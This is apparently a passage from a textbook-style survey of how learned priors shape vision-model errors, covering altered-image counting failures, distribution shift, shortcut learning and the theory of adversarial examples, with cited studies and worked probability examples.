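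Newer models do better but still fail often. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6%.

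People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but this figure is based on the majority answer of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The rise from 2% to about 50% does not measure progress alone, because the two studies used different objects, sizes of change, and answer formats. CounterCount's models chose from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures gave the object's normal number of parts, so most of the errors were not ordinary miscounts. The models gave this number far more often when a part was missing than when one had been added. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5, which counted correctly in 93.2% of original images but 15.1% of altered ones, where 84.5% of its answers matched the expected count. On the study's medical images, its accuracy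 fell from 60.8% to 31.5%.

These errors resemble the illusions that a good prior produces, since animals with an extra leg are extremely rare. Suppose one dog photograph in 100,000 shows a dog with five legs. Suppose also that a system counts five legs on 95% of five-legged dogs and mistakenly on 1% of four-legged ones. In 100,000 photographs, it will count five legs on about 1,000 normal dogs and at most one abnormal dog, so it should answer "four" even when it counts five.

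This defence fails once the system has reason to expect altered pictures. If half of the dogs have five legs, the same count of five is right about 99% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images had been altered and to count only what they saw, but average accuracy rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting some of the models reason before answering raised accuracy by about as much.

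Vision encoders can capture details that the full models get wrong. Vo and colleagues found that a simple readout of vision encoders could count legs with 95% accuracy. Removing the background from altered pictures raised the models' average score from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognizing a familiar scene encourages the usual answer. These errors therefore come partly from how the models combine the image with what they have learned, and better training might fix this.

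So far, such training has not transferred well. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models to count the legs of computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. On Vo and colleagues' altered animals, both models scored 0% before training and at most 34.6% after it. They improved less, and less consistently, on other altered objects.

### A repair without retraining

The DataCV Challenge (2026), at the computer vision conference CVPR, invited teams to reduce such errors without training or fine-tuning a model. One task used yes-or-no questions about classic illusions, some in their original form and some altered so that the right answer changed. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and came second, with 90.48% accuracy on 630 images.

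Their program first identifies the type of illusion from keywords in the question, such as "length" or "color". It then usually changes the image to make the comparison easier. To compare two circles, for example, it removes their surroundings, mirrors one half of the image and lays it over the other, so any difference in size leaves a visible ring. The prompt names the illusion or describes what to look for in the changed image. The model answers five times, and the program uses the majority answer.

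A basic version of the system scored 56.67%. Better image processing raised this to 73.10%, and the new prompts and voting raised it to 90.48%. In a separate comparison on a small sample, using five votes instead of one added only 3.4 points, so the prompts probably contributed most of the last gain.

The final system got 98.57% of the original illusions right but only 82.38% of the altered ones. One reason may be that its Müller-Lyer prompt tells the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference is "truly dramatic", which helps with equal lines but causes errors with unequal ones. If the system's overall error rate on altered illusions carried over to a factory that compares parts, it would miss about 18 of every 100 real differences.

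Zha and colleagues report no results on ordinary photographs, where their method might reduce accuracy considerably. A keyword search can't tell whether an image contains an illusion, so a question about the color of a car would trigger the same processing as one about a color illusion. Removing the surroundings also discards information that people use correctly. In a photograph of a real checker-shadow board, for example, it would remove the shadow that reveals which check is lighter.

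Changing only the prompt can also reduce accuracy. When Sun and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to ignore prior knowledge, its accuracy on plain figures with equal targets fell from 98% to 64%, although most models lost little or no accuracy on these figures. Applying the repair only when the model detects an illusion may not prevent such losses, because VLMs also detect illusions in pictures that contain none, as Ullman's ordinary ducks and Watanabe's controls show.

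## Learned priors outside controlled environments

Engineers can deal with ambiguous images by controlling the scene to remove most of the ambiguity, or by giving the system enough knowledge to choose well among the scenes that could have produced the image. Factories usually control the scene. Suppose a camera checks bottle caps on a conveyor belt. A housing keeps out daylight, a lamp of known strength lights every cap from the same angle, and a rail guides each cap to the same spot. If the lamp has strength 0.8 and a pixel has intensity 0.4, the surface must reflect half the light. The program can compare each image with one of a perfect cap and reject caps that differ too much, so it needs only weak priors and hardly any knowledge of bottles.

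Nobody can control the light on a street, where the animals stand on a farm, or which way up a chair lies in a home. A vision system in these places needs strong priors. It learns them mostly from past images, and they help only as long as the new surroundings resemble the old ones. Surroundings can change in a factory too. If the lamp fades to 0.6, the same cap gives an intensity of 0.3, and the program will estimate its reflectance as 0.375 instead of 0.5. The engineer can correct for this by placing a card of known grey beside the belt, but far too many things can change on a street to correct for each one this way.

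### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a system was trained on and those it receives in use. Fog, blur or heavy compression can corrupt the image. The camera may view familiar objects from an unfamiliar angle, the place may be new, or the objects may be of a kind absent from the training images. Real shifts tend to combine these changes. A delivery robot moved from Seville to Oslo in January encounters snow, low sun and different road signs at once.

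Corruption is the easiest kind of image change to study because a program can produce it. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet test pictures, each at five strengths. They measured average accuracy over these changes, whereas researchers who study deliberate attacks look for the worst small change they can find.

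Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and set AlexNet's score at 100. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, compared with 45% fewer on clean ones. They concluded that networks had become more accurate but hardly any better at withstanding corruption itself.

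Whether that counts as progress depends on the measure. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines "effective robustness" as a model's accuracy after a shift divided by its accuracy before. A model that falls from 60% to 48% scores higher (80%) than one that falls from 90% to 68% (76%), though the second is more accurate even after the shift and would be the better choice. Other researchers use the term for how far a model's accuracy after a shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

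Testing networks on new viewpoints and places requires new photographs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app specified which of four rooms and three camera angles to use, and which of 50 ways to turn the object. The 50,000 pictures include scenes people rarely photograph, such as chairs lying on their backs and kettles in bedrooms. On the 113 kinds of object in both collections, six networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%.

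The breakdown of the errors makes this result persuasive. For one of the networks, accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between camera angles and 20 between rotations. When Barbu and colleagues kept only pictures taken in favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level, so poor picture quality can't have been the main cause. Retraining the network's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 per class raised it to only 50%. On most other collections, eight pictures per class add about 37 points.

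Computer-made corruption can help engineers find the pictures a classifier is likely to get wrong, but it can't fully replace such photographs because robustness to it doesn't always carry over to natural shifts. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on pictures that had been displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again. They ranked the pictures by how badly each classifier did on artificially corrupted copies. Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of the pictures contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. When the pictures were ranked by the classifier's confidence in the clean version instead, the riskiest 20% contained 58% and 36%.

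### Where the expectations come from

A network gets its most basic priors from how often things appear in its training images, and those frequencies may not favour the cues its designer has in mind. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

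Training had not required networks to use more than small local details. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of a cat, still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses for 70% of the pictures.

Designers can change what a network learns by augmentation, which means altering training images without changing their correct labels. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer predicted the label. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on these images, classified by shape 81% of the time. Training on the repainted images alone reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a network trained on both kinds of image and then on photographs alone reached 76.7%. The network trained only on repainted images was also more accurate under almost every kind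 of distortion except blur, although it had not been trained on distorted images.

It is less clear that a preference for shape caused this improvement. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network gets the same shape score whether it names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%, or the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Many of the mixed pictures are also hard to recognize. When ImageNet networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

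*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background raises an ordinary network's shape score about as much as training on stylized pictures does. The score therefore partly measures how well a network ignores the background. Training on stylized pictures does make networks more robust, but the reason may not be that they rely more on shape.

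Augmentation also depends on the designer knowing what will vary. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types.

A network's architecture also supplies priors. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that an edge or an eye looks the same wherever it appears. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) goes further with a network whose internal features rotate with the image when it is turned by 90 degrees. When trained on one collection of pet photographs and tested on dogs photographed elsewhere with other cameras, this network beat the ordinary version by 15.3 points. On tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data, its lead was only 2.3 points overall.

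The built-in assumption helped more on the pet collection, even though dogs have a natural way up and tissue does not. This is probably because the pet collection is much smaller, so the assumption made up for more missing data.

The largest gains have come from pretraining on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network to convert pictures into lists of numbers and another to convert text. Training brings each picture's numbers close to those of its caption. CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picking the closest, and it needs no training specific to that task. It matched an older classifier on ImageNet and did far better on sketches, artworks and ObjectNet.

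Captions may help by drawing attention to what an object is rather than its surface. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with language guidance relied more on shape and less on texture, although it used mixed pictures of the kind that Kim and colleagues criticize.

Researchers usually test such models on four variants of ImageNet, described in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). These contain, respectively, new photographs gathered by the original method, sketches, art and other renditions, and unaltered photographs that ImageNet classifiers often misclassify. Some recent systems keep adjusting CLIP during use, based on the unlabelled images it processes. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports the best results among these methods on all four sets, beating the strongest earlier one by only 0.7 to 1.7 points.

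Large-scale pretraining has not made vision models robust to even the simplest kind of shift. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine ordinary edits, such as compression and changes in brightness, and found them "generally non-robust". Further training on such edits improved their robustness without making them less useful.

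### A cow on the beach

Most beaches have no cows, and a good vision system should take this into account. Suppose that for every beach photograph with a cow there are 1,000 without one, so the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. A photograph contains a blurred brown shape that is 200 times as likely to appear if a cow is there as if none is. Multiplying the odds gives

(1 / 1,000) × 200 = 1 / 5

Odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of about 17%, so the system should answer "no cow". If there is a cow, the system misses it. As with the Gaussian prior for grey surfaces, a rule with a low average error gets an uncommon scene wrong.

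If the brown shape appears in 80% of 100 beach photographs with cows and 0.4% of 100,000 without, the system will detect it in 80 real cows and 400 driftwood logs, dogs and deckchairs. A system that ignored the prior and reported a cow whenever it detected the shape would find the 80 cows but raise 400 false alarms. Using the prior prevents all 400 false alarms, but the system misses the 80 cows. In a pasture, where the prior odds of a cow are 1 to 4, the same shape would have a 98% probability of being a cow, and the system would report it.

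Missing the cow is a fault if the system's prior odds are wrong for the place. On a beach where a herd rests most afternoons, the true odds of a cow might be 1 to 10, and the brown shape would then be a cow with a probability of 95%. Missing the cow is also a fault if the system gives too little weight to the animal's appearance. A sharp close-up might favour a cow by a million to one, which outweighs the prior odds for the beach by a factor of a thousand, so a system that still fails to report the cow is not using the prior correctly.

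Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) open *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with photographs of cows. A commercial labelling service identified a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top labels for a cow on a beach were terms such as "water" and "seashore". To measure the problem, they used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal moves in front of them. They trained a classifier on images from 10 sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from the same sites on other days and from nine new sites with the same species.

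Beery and colleagues' classifier was wrong on 19% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41% of those from new ones. When they trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping roughly halved the gap between familiar and new sites, which suggests that the background caused much of it. The background can't have caused the whole gap, unless the strip left in each crop was enough to cause the rest. The new sites also differed in lighting, type of camera and how close the animals came.

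Object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find, can miss or mislabel objects when an unexpected one is added to a scene. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph into different positions in a picture of a living room. The detector missed the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

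Unusual combinations of objects explain only part of this, because similar errors occurred when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in its own picture. The unnaturally sharp edges of a cut-out may also contribute, as may the detector's rectangular boxes, which include whatever surrounds the object. Effects at a distance were also fairly uncommon. Across 29 pictures, the pasted object noticeably changed the other detections in 20.6% of its positions, but in only 4.5% when it covered none of the other objects.

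In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos attributed the detectors' errors to processing each image in a single pass. These detectors had no way to look again at a confusing scene, as people do.

### Whether newer models still fail

Newer models have far more training data, and some can reason before they answer, but unlikely scenes still cause errors. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that suited their scenes, such as a baseball bat on a baseball field. GPT-5 answered all of them correctly. The researchers then used the same pictures but asked about objects that were there but didn't suit the scene, or that suited it but weren't there. GPT-5's score fell to about 61 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. For example, it missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball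 field that had none.

Li and colleagues argue that poor visibility can't explain the drop, because the pictures were identical. But the questions were about different objects, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than the bat. Their larger test of 2,000 questions has the same weakness, because it draws its out-of-place objects from the smaller ones in each picture. On that test, the small Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80, the best of 18 VLMs, and GPT-5 scored 79. The false reports of missing objects are better evidence of a strong prior, because a ball's small size can't explain why a model reports one that isn't there.

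The train and ball examples are not evidence about models released in 2026. The closest evidence on those models comes from CounterCount, in which models such as Claude Sonnet 5 often miscounted the parts of altered objects. However, CounterCount tested unlikely objects rather than unlikely places.

### Priors and shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label only in the training data. Snow was a shortcut for the classifier that mistook huskies for wolves. A useful prior also holds where the system is deployed. Cows need grass, so a photo of a beach is less likely to contain a cow almost anywhere in the world. But a bush that often has a bobcat beside it predicts bobcats only at the camera trap facing it. The same network can learn both kinds of cue from the same backgrounds.

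Ordinary testing can't separate stable causes from accidental links, because both raise accuracy on new pictures from the same source. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that observations alone are generally not enough to tell them apart. Doing so requires some causal knowledge or data from different environments. Beery and colleagues obtained such data by keeping whole sites out of the training set. A random split would have put pictures from every site in both the training and test sets and hidden most of the problem.

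Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in VLMs by starting from 11,225 wrong answers by GPT-4o. They kept 124 cases in which a person agreed that a misleading cue caused the error and in which generated pictures with the cue led to more errors than pictures without it. In one, an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is shining. All 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, partly because every question was one that GPT-4o had already got wrong. On the generated pictures, which avoid some of that selection bias, the best model scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions.

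Warning the models about misleading cues helped, but GPT-4o still reached only 42% on the original pictures. Removing the cue can do more in some settings. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) finds and deletes the parts of CLIP's embeddings that describe the background. On camera-trap pictures, this tripled CLIP's accuracy, but only from 6.2% to 18.8%. Recognizing animals in new regions remains a research problem, and *WildIng* (2026) proposes another model for it, tested on pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

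Removing the background from an image also removes the useful prior it provides. When an animal is a grey blur at dusk, knowing that the camera is in a savanna may be the best evidence of what the animal is.

### Does more data remove the errors?

The optimistic view is that shortcuts come from narrow data, so a collection with enough cows on beaches would teach a network what a cow looks like apart from grass. The largest test of this idea partly supports it. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 CLIP-type models trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion pictures. In their hardest test, each model had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures where the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could both be misleading. They scored each model on its worst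 result among the eight combinations of car, background and second object.

The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the rankings by size and by accuracy agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest combination of cars and cues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Models trained on more data were therefore better at resisting misleading cues, while larger models had no clear advantage. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 4.2 on the cars, and about as many improved as got worse. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so much larger ones might behave differently.

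They also credit careful data selection with a gain of 25 points, based on two collections of similar size whose models averaged 78.7% and 54.1%. The models also differed in design, so selection may not account for the whole gain. In their own figures, models trained on a filtered collection of about a billion pictures averaged 62.0%, the same as models trained on its unfiltered counterpart.

The pessimistic view is that more data only moves the errors to rarer scenes. Suppose a certain object appears in a certain setting once in 10 million web pictures. A collection of 400 million pictures, the number used to train the original CLIP, would contain about 40 examples, and one of 12.8 billion would contain about 1,280. But if the combination occurred once in 10 billion pictures, even the larger collection would contain only one or two. Barbu and colleagues make a similar point about rare events,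 and cite evidence that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) gives this view some support. CLIP's accuracy on a pair of concepts depended strongly on how often the two had appeared together in its training data, and the pattern persisted in larger models built on CLIP. If CLIP fully separated objects from the things they usually appear with, this frequency should have made little difference.

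Both views can be right about the same system. As errors become limited to rarer scenes, their total number falls, and someone sorting holiday photographs may never notice the ones that remain. But a car that drives for millions of hours will meet many scenes that are each extremely rare. Collecting more pictures from the same source also leaves the same gaps. If people seldom photograph overturned chairs, ten times as many of their photographs will still show mostly upright ones.

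The disagreement is over whether a network can learn to discount misleading cues in general, without training on examples of each. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures for some of their shortcuts. Its accuracy on shortcuts left out of the training rose from 35% to 78%, so the training did generalize. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, probably because the cues it had learned to discount were usually right.

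## Adversarial examples and whether they can be eliminated

Someone sorting holiday photographs can ignore errors that occur only in images that rarely turn up by chance, but an attacker can create such images on purpose. One example is the altered photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon.

### The formal definition

An exact definition of an adversarial example needs a measure of the change and a limit on its size. Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, let c be its correct label, and let f be the classifier. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

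f(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 allows each number to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

This definition assumes that a change within the budget never alters the right answer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compare it with two others. One requires only that the classifier's answer change, and the other requires that the answer be wrong for the altered image. All three nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and very small changes.

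Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers use the strongest attacks they know. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the measured figure is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. One standard network in the study classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 0%.

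The two figures can differ this much because standard accuracy is an average and robust accuracy depends on the worst case. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to 17 values within the budget, which allows about 10^3,780 altered pictures. The original picture counts as a failure if even one of them fools the network. If one in a trillion did, random testing would almost never find one.

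### Are they the machine's illusions?

Human illusions usually depend on plainly visible features rather than tiny changes to an image. The checker-shadow figure, for example, needs a cylinder, a shadow and a checkerboard. Neural networks can be fooled by much smaller changes. Malekzadeh Goradel's group measured how large a change it takes to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For a standard ResNet-50 classifying food photographs of 400 by 400 pixels, a root-mean-square change of about a third of one step on the 255-step scale of pixel values was enough.

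Adversarial errors are systematic in that a network gives the same wrong answer to the same altered image every time, and other networks often give it too. Human illusions are also repeatable, but they follow rules that predict new cases, such as that a grey patch looks lighter on a darker background. An adversarial change usually looks like faint noise, and it is hard to see any rule in it.

Corney and Lotto define an illusion as an error in which experience makes the wrong source of an image the most likely one. Whether errors on adversarial examples fit this definition depends on what the network has learned to detect.

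### Predictive features that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks rely partly on "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the label well but make no sense to people, and a small change can remove or reverse them. Suppose a faint texture appears in 90% of cat photographs and 10% of dog photographs. A network that uses the texture will classify ordinary photographs more accurately, but it may classify a dog as a cat if someone adds the texture to the dog's photograph.

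*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarizes the two main experiments. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong answer it had been designed to produce. The labels would look like mistakes to a person, but the networks then classified ordinary pictures well, so they must have learned something useful from patterns that people don't notice. In the second, removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images.

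This would explain why different networks make the same errors, since they learn the same features from similar data. It would also make many adversarial examples illusions in Corney and Lotto's sense. In the training images, the faint texture nearly always came from a cat, so predicting "cat" from it was reasonable for ordinary photographs. The prediction failed because someone chose an exception.

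Non-robust features probably don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights. Such a bug is not an illusion, because nothing in the training data made the wrong answer likely.

The features also vary. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some are small fragments of patterns that people use, while others are artifacts of the dataset. Better data could remove an artifact, which is a shortcut like the snow behind the wolves. But a designer might want to keep a faint pattern that really distinguishes cats from dogs, because it would be knowledge that people lack.

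### Whether people share the errors

Elsayed and colleagues showed that altered pictures can mislead people who see them for a fraction of a second. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind later removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They made two altered copies of the same picture, so that networks might, for example, label one copy of an omelette a cat and the other a truck. About 390 people saw such pairs side by side and had to say which copy was more cat-like or, in other rounds, more truck-like. Because the question varied, a general preference for the sharper copy could not explain the results.

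If the changes had no effect, people would pick the copy that matched the question half the time. When no colour value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, they picked it 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. Across limits from 2 to 16 steps, people picked the matching copy about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Convolutional networks and transformers both predicted the direction of the effect, so the researchers attribute it to statistical patterns in natural images rather than to a brain-like network design.

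The effect is reliable but very small. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, since neither picture looked anything like a cat. People are slightly sensitive to the pattern that fools the network, but they made few errors when asked directly what an altered picture showed.

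An earlier dispute shows how much such results depend on the question people are asked. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess how a machine will label an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that participants were mostly making educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, and from the short list of options. When these factors were controlled, their agreement with the machine fell to near chance.

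Larger changes can strongly affect how people categorize an image if the right network is used to design the changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared standard networks with networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses altered images with their correct labels and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. They altered animal pictures within an L2 budget of 30, showed each for 200 milliseconds, and asked people to choose among nine categories. Changes designed with the standard network had almost no effect. With an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

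For pictures of this size, a budget of 30 allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps out of 255, far more than the 2 steps in the DeepMind study. The resulting pictures are also doubtful as adversarial examples for people. If nine in ten viewers no longer see a dog, the picture may now show something else. A network that still labelled it "dog" would then score as robust but be wrong. A fixed budget is therefore a poor guide to whether the correct label has changed.

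These results suggest that adversarial training makes networks more like human vision, and brain scans partly support this. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks, but not standard ones, resemble the brain in which small image changes affect them.

The resemblance is only partial. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four adversarially trained classifiers disagree. For example, one classifier favoured "lion" and the other "container ship". Sixty people chose between the two labels. On the pictures made to set it against another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of other viewers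 predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

The design did not force this result, because a classifier with human-like categories would have matched people on these pictures about as well as other viewers did, while its rivals failed. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not match people any better. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images, and these pictures were further away.

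Many adversarial examples may therefore be illusions of the machine, but they are rarely human-like illusions.

### Why high dimensions make errors hard to avoid

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked whether some problems leave every classifier vulnerable. Their proof relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. An image made of n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional space.

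On a globe, the northern hemisphere covers half the surface. Extending it south of the equator by a tenth of the Earth's radius, about 640 kilometres, increases its share to 55%. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same extension covers more than 99.5% of the surface, because almost all of the surface lies close to the equator. In n dimensions, extending a half-sphere of radius 1 by a distance ε covers a share of at least

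1 − √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality adds that any other region covering at least half the sphere grows at least as much, whatever its shape. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a label that the classifier gives to at most half of the space. The other labels cover the rest, which is at least half.
2. Extend the region of the other labels by ε. It now covers nearly everything.
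3. Nearly every point with the chosen label is therefore within ε of a point with a different label, and the safe points occupy a tiny volume.
4. If images of the chosen class are spread out enough, few of them can fit into that volume. The others are either misclassified already or have an adversarial example.

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere, but a similar result holds. After correcting a misprint, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the probability that an image of the class is misclassified or vulnerable, for the L2 norm, as at least

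1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the maximum density of the class's images relative to an even spread over the cube. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and a budget of 2 makes more than 99.9999% of its images vulnerable. By comparison, opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

The same geometry places a classifier's errors close to its correct answers. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier must say which sphere a point lies on. They proved that if it errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error can't be much more than

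Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. These errors lay on the sphere itself, so the network was failing on inputs like those it was trained on.

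A perfect, robust classifier exists for this task. It checks only whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre, so no change smaller than 0.15 can cause an error. A simple network learned a perfect solution from unlimited data. But when Gilmer and colleagues started such a network at a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss, which training is designed to reduce, kept falling while the worst-case loss rose sharply. Errors appeared after about 1,000 steps.

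### What the theorems assume

Gilmer and colleagues' theorem applies to classifiers that make some errors, on data spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers even perfect classifiers, but only because its definition of an adversarial example includes any change of answer. If a classifier is right everywhere, a change to an image that alters its answer also alters the right answer, so people would no longer see the original content.

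Shafahi and colleagues also assume the classifier must label every point in the cube, including pure noise. The theorem might not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", although an attacker could still make such a classifier useless by altering ordinary images so that it gives that answer.

Their most important assumption, that U is not enormous, is almost certainly false for natural images. Suppose each picture in a class consists of 3,072 numbers, and the class uses only half the range of each number. The class then occupies 1/2^3,072 of the cube, so U is at least 2^3,072, or about 10^925. At that value, the formula guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 23 between two random points in the cube. Real photographs are far more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

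*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) formalized this objection by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated, meaning that a small volume contains a large share of the probability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then estimated the volumes occupied by classes of seeds, dishes and computer-generated pictures. The volumes shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. The resulting lower bound on vulnerability was uninformative because it was below zero, and vulnerability can't be negative. The estimates are rough, since the researchers had to expand a few hundred photographs per class to at least 30,000 by flipping, cropping and filtering them.

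Robustness requires small volume, but it also requires the classes to lie far enough apart, and that distance is generally too hard to measure for natural images. The objection therefore leaves no proof that adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs, but it doesn't prove that they can be avoided.

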